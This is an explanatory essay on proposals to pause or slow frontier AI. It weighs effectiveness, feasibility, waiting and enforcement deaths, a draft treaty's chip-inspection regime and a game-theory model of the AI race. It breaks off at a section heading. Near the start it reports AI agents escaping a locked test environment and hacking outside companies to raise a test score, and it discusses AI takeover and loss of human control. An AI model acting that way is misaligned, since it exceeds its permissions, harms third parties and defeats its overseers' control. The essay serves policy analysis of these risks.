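# Judging proposals to pause or delay advanced AI: effectiveness, feasibility, deaths and the ethics of the trade-off

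## What is a proposal to pause AI, and how can it be judged?

A proposal to pause AI is a plan to stop or slow some part of frontier AI development, usually to give safety research, law and public debate time to catch up. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Many of the proposals are about superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. A pause is a stop to a defined part of frontier AI development, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Delay is a broader term for any later arrival of a given AI capability, whether the cause is a pause, a slower pace of work or a side effect of another policy. For example, export controls on computer chips can delay a country's AI even if no one there has agreed to pause.

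Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says he fears losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Others fear that everyone could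 die. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the “most likely outcome” of the present course, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Who would act

A unilateral pause is one that a company or country makes without agreement from its rivals. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Heads of AI companies have more often offered a conditional pause, which starts or continues only if others also stop. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Lord Hunt, a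 Labour member of the British House of Lords, saw no sign in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the companies could or would do this, and concluded that governments had to act.

A single government can act within its own territory, and it does not have to restrict AI training directly. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (March 2026), would ban the construction of new data centres, where companies train and run AI, in the United States until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers.

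The remaining route is a treaty. In September 2026 Sanders urged President Trump and President Xi of China to use their coming summit to negotiate a treaty that would pause AI and ban superintelligence (NDTV, 2026). Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, had drafted a treaty of that kind in 2025. After Xi's visit, the White House announced far more modest measures, including a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) applauded the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

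### What would stop, and what became of each call

The early landmark was an open letter of March 2023 calling for a fixed pause. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted AI laboratories to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at once and for no less than half a year. If the laboratories refused, governments were to impose a moratorium, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders recalled in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. No leading laboratory stopped, and no government imposed the moratorium. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of 2023. He likens studying those models for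 this purpose to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

In October 2025 a coalition of AI scientists, Nobel laureates, faith leaders and public figures made a different demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to Hunt, the prohibition was to last until there was scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. The proposal set no end date, and because it required public support, safety research alone could not end the pause. Governments that took up the issue over the following year called for less. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration at the United Nations that AI must stay under human control. The next day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the group that published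 the 2023 letter, welcomed the calls for pacing in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) but said they fell short of practical solutions. He wanted every country to immediately halt the most dangerous lines of work, above all recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. The letter did not call for a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces the text and estimates the share of each company's staff who signed, using LinkedIn figures for staff numbers: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub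 Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz considered this a strength, because people could sign without believing that it was already time to slow down. By December the United States had its hotline with China, but Trump had rejected the kind of international governance that could use the tools the letter sought.

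Amodei's essay of September 2026 went further and called for an immediate slowdown. “Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress”, he wrote; companies should take the time to make their models safe, and outsiders should confirm that they have done so. His plan had three parts: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. By the end of November Anthropic had begun to work with such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to admit them too. The other two parts had not been put into practice. Amodei's November sequel outlines a possible law whose principles include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, says he wants Congress to make every frontier company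 wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to build the next one, and points out that Anthropic had bound itself to only 14. The work had not visibly slowed either. WPXI reported that some weeks before the sequel METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

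Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligent AI. He announced the bill on September 3 and unveiled it three weeks later with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. A company that broke the prohibition would face the “corporate death penalty”, and a person could get up to 20 years in prison.

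What a ban would cover depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That bar is far lower than “greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work”. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. The objection has force because the bill states no threshold for “match” or “broad range”, but it applies to the drafting more than to the idea of a ban. Neither this bill nor the data-centre bill had become law by December 2026. The Los Angeles Times considered the ban unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats then won the November midterm elections,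 but Trump remained opposed to broad restrictions. A bill that has not passed also lapses when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to start again.

Also in November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a stop that depends on a safety condition. All developers would commit not to cross certain capability limits until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later in a company post. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they wanted common rules because OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and lost ground to competitors as a result. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes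 industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki had not named a first limit or a date.

### Four tests

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI “both infeasible and undesirable” and gave different kinds of reasons. If authoritarian states would continue regardless, a general pause would not hold. If AI will cure diseases, a pause would delay the cures. If companies can build AI safely without a pause, pausing would remove less danger. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false, so a proposal has to be judged on several questions.

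A proposal's effectiveness is how much it would lower the catastrophe probability if it went ahead. The catastrophe probability, informally called “P(doom)”, is the probability that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. If this probability is *p* without the proposal and *r* with it, effectiveness is *p* − *r*. Even a long delay may leave *r* equal to *p* if nobody uses the time. Amodei made essentially this complaint about the 2023 letter, but he says an extra year or two of work on the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

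Feasibility is how likely the actors are to adopt a proposal, carry it out and keep to it. The signers of the July letter wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, which is a claim about feasibility and leaves open whether slowing down would help. If a proposal goes ahead with probability *f*, and a failed attempt leaves the danger unchanged, the expected reduction in catastrophe probability is *f* × (*p* − *r*). But a failed attempt could also increase the danger. If only the careful countries kept to a treaty, for example, the careless ones could take the lead.

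The third test is to count two kinds of deaths. Waiting deaths are deaths during a delay that earlier advanced AI would have prevented, so their number depends on how soon AI produces cures and how fast they reach people. Amodei's father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. No pause was involved, but a delay to AI could put other patients in the same position. Enforcement deaths are deaths from the steps that people take to bring about or enforce a delay, including war. The usual example of a proposal that risks them is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which calls for willingness to bomb a rogue data centre. Most moral views treat killings by people differently from deaths by disease that faster technology might have prevented, even where the totals are equal.

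A proposal is acceptable if it is morally permissible given its means, its harms and who bears them. Deaths weigh heavily, but twenty years in prison, the loss of a business and the loss of freedom to do research are also harms. It also matters whether the people harmed agreed to the policy, did something to deserve the harm or merely stood in the way.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, because they disagree about whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Human extinction is then terrible for the roughly eight billion people alive, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss. On the impersonal view, the lives of people who might come to exist also count in favour of an outcome. Extinction is then much worse because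 it also prevents all later generations from existing, and even a small reduction in its probability can outweigh a great many deaths today.

### Three ways to gain five years

To illustrate the tests, suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20%, and five more years of safety research before superintelligence would reduce it to 10%. Three proposals would each provide those five years.

- Under a verified treaty, the governments concerned are willing to sign, and inspectors can check the data centres. It has an 80% chance of holding.
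- An unsigned treaty has the same text, word for word, but no government will put its name to it.
- A great war destroys the chip factories and data centres and halts the industry. It also kills 50 million people. Safety researchers are assumed to go on working through it.

All three score the same on delay (five years) and on effectiveness (each would lower the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points if it happened), but they differ in feasibility. The verified treaty has an expected reduction of 0.8 × 10, or eight points. The unsigned treaty has an expected reduction of zero, and it causes no waiting deaths because superintelligence arrives on the old schedule. The war doesn't require anyone to sign, and its expected reduction is the full ten points, which is more than the verified treaty's.

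A war to enforce the pause and a verified treaty that holds would both make patients wait five years. The war ranks lower only because it would also kill 50 million people. Even so, a simple count of lives could favour war over doing nothing, because cutting the risk of losing all eight billion people by ten percentage points saves 800 million lives in expectation, sixteen times the number the war would kill. Most people would still refuse to start such a war, for a reason that counting lives alone cannot capture.

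## How much danger would a delay remove?

In the example of three ways to gain five years, the extra time halved the probability of catastrophe by assumption. A delay makes superintelligence safer mainly through what people learn and build during it, so time alone would not have that effect.

### What time can buy

Researchers can use a delay to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and on ways of seeing what happens inside a model. Evaluators can design better tests, and governments can set up a regulator and train inspectors. Companies and states can strengthen their defences, for example by fixing software before an AI attacks it or by stockpiling vaccines.

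There is little evidence on how fast any of these improve. The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Companies can measure how much work they do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after its agents escaped in July. But that work could have removed a great deal of danger or almost none.

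Tests may be too coarse to show whether a delay has worked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models a series of tests in which a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Such tests can distinguish a terrible system from a passable one, but usually not a 10% risk from a 20% risk, a difference equal to the whole benefit of the delay in the five-year example. Institutions have moved slowly, as the fate of the 2023 letter and of Sanders's bills shows. Defences have no common measure, because a repaired program and a stockpiled vaccine protect against different attacks.

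### Risk that builds up and risk taken once

Each year of delay brings some chance of nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by people misusing existing AI, and this risk accumulates the longer the world waits. By contrast, humanity takes the risk of the transition to superintelligence only once, at whatever level that risk has reached by then. A superintelligence that stayed under control might also protect people against war and pandemics, so postponing it could prolong their exposure to both.

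Damon Binder proposed a rule for this trade-off in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to go ahead is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. "Safety" here means the probability that the transition goes well. If the transition risk is *r* and falls by a fraction *g* each year, waiting a year raises safety from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r*(1 − *g*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional gain, *gr*/(1 − *r*), exceeds the yearly background risk.

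Suppose the transition risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, while the background risk is 0.5% a year. The first year of waiting raises the probability of a safe transition from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, which is five times the background risk. After about fourteen years the transition risk is below 5%, and the gain from another year of waiting is smaller than the background risk. If the transition risk instead fell by only a fiftieth each year, the first year's gain would be 0.5%, no more than the background risk, and there would be no reason to wait. The rule can therefore support anything from no delay to more than a decade, depending on a rate of safety progress that nobody has measured. It also counts only the survival of humanity and leaves out waiting deaths.

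The background risk may also change during a delay. Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence would be more likely to raise death rates than to lower them quickly. They could provoke a great war or spread the means to make bioweapons, whereas new medicines have to go through long trials. If he is right, each month of waiting becomes more dangerous as AI gets closer to superintelligence.

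### Early or late

Bostrom argues that a pause is most valuable once the dangerous system exists but before its developers release it or run it at full scale. Researchers can then probe the actual system, watch how it fails and use its abilities to speed up their own work, whereas earlier they can study only weaker predecessors and don't know which design will matter. He calls the resulting progress a “safety windfall”. In his model, safety improves very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, then no faster than before the system existed, and eventually hardly at all. The best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. He advises moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing. The stages are plausible, but he assumed their speeds rather than measuring them.

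It may be impossible to stop that late. Bostrom himself says the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a company that paused alone with a finished system would soon lose its lead. Developers would also have to recognise the right moment to stop, which could pass within weeks if AI were already speeding up its own development.

Gan models the question of timing for one leading company. The model runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control, whether or not everyone dies. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, though over a different period. The company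 uses half its computing power to make its models more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

Danger in the model has two sources. One is running a model of a given capability, which adds risk every month (Gan's "state hazard"). The other is moving up to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, which adds risk for each unit of capability gained, however long the move takes ("step hazard"). The danger in any month is

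(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the monthly risk from running the current model, *k* is the risk per unit of new capability, *v* is the speed at which capability rises, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks in the same proportion. Both *h* and *k* rise steeply with capability, and capability itself rises fastest at the end. As a result, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months.

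Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. He chose this figure so that his model would reproduce another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that strict safety rules could cut the 75% to about 40%. On this assumption, the best time to pause is at the beginning, because the first AI model is nearly harmless to keep running and whatever researchers learn protects every later one. If the company pauses for a year then, moves the computing power it used for capability research into safety, and afterwards follows its old path a year late, the probability falls from 75% to 15%.

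He also tried assumptions closer to Bostrom's, in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies to the final system. The best pause then begins in month 9.2 and leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, against 30% for an immediate pause. Even under these assumptions, waiting gains only three percentage points, and that gain depends on the company managing to stop in month nine.

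Bostrom and Gan differ partly because they imagine different pauses. Bostrom's developers study a system they have not yet released, while Gan's company keeps running its newest model, so the danger from that model continues during the pause. A late pause looks much better than it does in Gan's model if developers can reliably contain a finished system, but nobody can assume that after the escape of OpenAI's agents.

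### A pause that teaches nothing

Gan finds that a pause is useless or worse if safety research achieves nothing and computing power doesn't grow. The company runs its current model for extra months and learns nothing from them.

An early pause still helps if computing power keeps growing, because the company then spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. Its computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so after a year it has four times as much and, under Gan's assumptions, does research twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. By his formula, a twelve-month pause at the start delays the final system by only about five months.

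To compare the gain and the loss, Gan adds up the monthly danger into a total *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. A year's pause at the start adds 0.028 to *H* during the wait and subtracts 0.201 afterwards, so the probability falls to about 70%. The later reduction in *H* hardly changes with the start date, but the increase during the wait grows with the danger of the model the company is running. The two are equal for a pause that begins in month 12.8. A later pause raises the probability of catastrophe if nothing is learned during it.

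Several assumptions drive this result.

- Computing power keeps growing during the pause. A treaty that also stopped the building of data centres would remove the benefit.
- Later models are far more dangerous to run than early ones. If all were equally dangerous, a pause that taught nothing would always add risk.
- Half the danger comes from running models. If all of it came from moving up to stronger ones, the pause would make no difference.
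- Moving twice as fast for half the time is no more dangerous. If haste makes each step riskier, the rush after the pause could do more harm than good.

A steady slowdown has the opposite effect from an early pause. If the company holds capability research to 7.7% of its computing power throughout, the final system arrives a year late, but the company spends longer at every dangerous level. If its safety research is useless, the slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Amodei's proposal to pace AI without halting it therefore depends more on productive safety research than an early pause does.

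Gan mainly asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on monthly danger and a limit on delay. In his example, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and no stage may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous to run under this ceiling, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take 17.2 months. The company has 30 months (the original 18 plus 12), but it also has to build the system in that time.

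If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. If it is at least 69% as productive, one policy can. Under that policy, the company spends a year only on safety, then repeats its old development path and puts all its spare computing power into safety. Customers get no service for 30 months, and at the 69% level an 8% probability of catastrophe remains. Gan leaves the question open between 57% and 69%. These results assume that the company obeys and that regulators can measure the danger, which they cannot do at present.

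### How a pause could add danger

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or just the campaign for one, could do harm. The most technical is overhang, a build-up of computing power or methods that allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends, leaving people no chance to get used to the systems in between. Critics reply that a real pause would stop work on chips and algorithms too, and that people can go on adapting to the AI they already have. But few proposals go that far. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advocate a ban that covers research into better algorithms, which a moratorium on data centres does not. Gan's result also shows that a faster pace after a pause is not always harmful. The harm depends on whether danger rises more than in proportion to speed, which is also unknown.

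A pause can also come too early, and people may then decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Defenders of a pause accept that this might have happened in 2023 but think it unlikely in 2026. Amodei's change of mind supports them, since he thought a pause in 2023 would be premature and now wants to slow down. Bostrom also worries that calls for a pause will go unheeded, no catastrophe will follow, and the people who gave the warning will lose credibility. Mowshowitz answers that someone who gave a catastrophe a real but limited probability should lose only a little credibility when it does not happen. That is logically correct, but Bostrom is worried about how the public will react, and the public may not reason so carefully.

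Several of the dangers are ways a pause could fail. Work could go underground or move to less careful companies and countries. An exemption for national security could push it into the military, where there is less outside scrutiny and more interest in weapons. Parties to a treaty could cheat. Badly written rules could produce safety theatre, in which companies fill in forms without reducing the real risks. Critics reply that these are all cases of not getting a pause, and do not show that racing ahead would be safer. That answers anyone who uses the list to argue for speed, but the harm from failure still counts against a particular bill or treaty that is likely to fail in one of these ways.

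Bostrom also fears that enforcement would create a powerful control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism. His critics point out that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without a totalitarian world order, and that large data centres are no harder to control. Their argument is reasonable while frontier AI needs large data centres, but it would no longer apply if the pause lasted until dangerous models could run on home computers, which Bostrom also lists as a possibility.

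A longer wait also prolongs exposure to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced. Critics ask why anyone should expect more advanced AI to reduce danger when nobody knows how to control it. Under Binder's rule, the answer depends on how large the transition risk still is. Some fear that a pause would cause a recession and turn people against one another. Critics reply that the economy managed without advanced AI before. Campaigning for a pause could also polarise opinion, intensify rivalry between countries and lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers, though critics say the companies were already pushing back. Bostrom grants that even a failed campaign could bring more money for safety work.

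The last fear is that a temporary pause becomes permanent. Critics reply that no realistic global pause would have a fixed length, and that it would end once the world agreed to end it. This concedes much of the point, because the world might never agree. Bostrom suggests that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may always prefer to wait a little longer. If a leading company pauses only for as long as its lead lasts, the pause is much less likely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A permanent ban that held would not make an AI catastrophe more likely, but the world would lose the cures and other benefits that safe superintelligence could have brought.

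### How much time is left

The faster AI improves, the less time is left for an early pause. The best outside evidence on how fast it is improving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated for 11 weeks and found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is right, a six-month delay now holds back about as much progress as a one-year delay used to, and safety researchers who work at their old speed have about half as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

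METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of it. This makes overhang a more serious concern, because a pause that stopped only large training runs would still let researchers use existing models to develop better methods.

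The estimate could be well off, since METR said the true figure might be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, adds that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Some of the acceleration also has an older cause. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

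Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

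METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or obstacles could still appear. People still do much of the research. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours was only 46% in October, up from 23% in March.

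None of these figures shows whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capability research. If it is, researchers will know as much about safety at each new level of capability as they would have at the old pace, only sooner. But legislatures and treaty negotiators will not speed up just because Anthropic is working twice as fast, so they will have half as long to act.

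## Could countries agree on a pause and check that it is kept?

Critics often say that an international pause is not feasible. They may mean that countries cannot stop AI development, probably will not, or do not want to, but only the first would rule out a pause.

### What "feasible" means

In 2012, the political philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith divided the obstacles to a political aim into hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, make an aim impossible. Soft constraints, such as a country's institutions, economy and culture, only make it harder to achieve, and people can change them over time. Inspectors cannot visit every computer on Earth on the day a treaty takes effect, which is a hard constraint. The need for a treaty to win two thirds of the United States Senate is a soft constraint, because getting those votes is difficult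 but possible.

Reaching an agreement and keeping it are also separate problems. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range missiles permanently, but the United States withdrew in 2019 and accused Russia of cheating. A pause, by contrast, could be stable once everyone had joined, but today's governments might have no way to reach that point.

Being unwilling to agree is also different from being unable to. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood has stressed that people are able to do things they are very unlikely to do. A billionaire can give away his fortune tomorrow, even if nobody expects him to. Leaders who could agree to a pause if they chose to therefore can't excuse themselves by saying that they won't. Everyone else still has to plan around their refusal. Finland, for example, can't sign a treaty for China, so its government has to predict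 what China will do.

Anyone choosing between proposals therefore needs to estimate the probability that governments both can and will carry each one out. A proposal with a 5% chance of success is worth a twentieth of what it would be worth if success were certain. That may be too little to justify the effort, but if the benefit is very large, it can still be worth more than a proposal certain to bring a small benefit.

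### What the 2025 draft would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what governments would have to do in a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. It defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The halt it proposes would last until developers could build such a system safely, which might take decades.

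The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, of which they would at first be the only members. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Other countries would have a reason to join because members would not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members.

The main limits apply to training, which creates or changes a model. The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

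| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The ban would have covered leading models of 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the computation used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

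### Counting and inspecting the chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days, and nobody could move AI chips without the technical body's approval.

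Running efficiently, 16 H100 chips take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with one unregistered cluster of that size could evade monitoring, but a banned training run would be impractically slow.

Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. For those, the police would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and tip-offs. New chips are easier to follow because TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

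Countries would also have to check what the chips were being used for. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the declared result. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference (running a finished model) does, so slow cables between the chips would allow inference but prevent large training runs. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

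A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, and a refusal would look suspicious. Even so, the veto weakens the draft's checks on secret sites, where the two countries trust each other least.

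### Restricting research

Chip counting would soon lose its value if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. After five years at that rate, an equally capable model would need 1/243 as much computation. A cluster that takes two years to train a model today could then train an equally capable one in three days.

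The draft therefore bans or controls research into better training methods for general AI, into training spread over many small sites, and into more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough to follow. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some technical knowledge of AI. People who reported secret work would have legal protection, and member countries would offer them asylum.

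### What the draft cannot do

Scher and colleagues call most of their numbers guesses. They concede that governments lacked the will to sign in 2025, that inspections could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its technical lead. Inspectors might also miss a few researchers developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers, and counting chips would not stop that work if it needed few of them.

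The withdrawal rule is another weakness. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters first. A government that wanted to race might refuse to do either, and the others would then have to choose between sanctions, force and letting it go ahead.

The draft is also dated, because it concentrates on training on the grounds that the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that inspectors would have to police inference as well once AI could do a large part of AI research. METR roughly estimates that using AI in research accounted for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, so inspectors may already need to know what finished models are working on. That is much harder to see from outside than a training run, and checking it would expose more of a company's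 secrets.

### Why each country might race

Even a treaty that inspectors could enforce needs governments that want to keep it. Critics often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off if both paused, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a superintelligence plan worth more than $53 billion around the time of the October 2025 call for a ban.

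*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this argument with a model of two countries that each either pause or race. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors, including Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In the model, if a racing country builds superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance that humans lose control of it, and both countries then suffer. If a pausing country builds it first, the result is safe.

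Suppose the two countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 100 points, a safe loss is worth 0, and loss of control is worth −100 to each country. A country that races alone wins 82% of the time, under Roussel and colleagues' assumption about how much speed it gains by neglecting safety. Its average payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100), or about 57. In each cell below, country A's payoff comes first.

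| Loss of control costs 100 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 6, 57 |
| **A races** | 57, 6 | 28, 28 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (57 against 50) or races (28 against 6). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 28 each, although each would have got 50 if both had paused. With these numbers the critics are right, and a promise to pause would not last without penalties for breaking it.

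Now suppose that each country thinks losing control would be four times as bad, and nothing else changes.

| Loss of control costs 400 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | −31, 20 |
| **A races** | 20, −31 | −18, −18 |

Each country now does better by pausing if it expects the other to pause, and by racing if it expects the other to race. A joint pause would therefore be stable, and the obstacle to reaching one is lack of trust.

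Inspections matter most in a case like this. With the numbers in the second table, A should pause if it is at least 31% sure that B will. If the harm from losing control were only 200, A would have to be at least 79% sure. So a country can accept imperfect inspections if it greatly fears losing control, but it needs much better evidence if it is less afraid.

### How bad losing control must be

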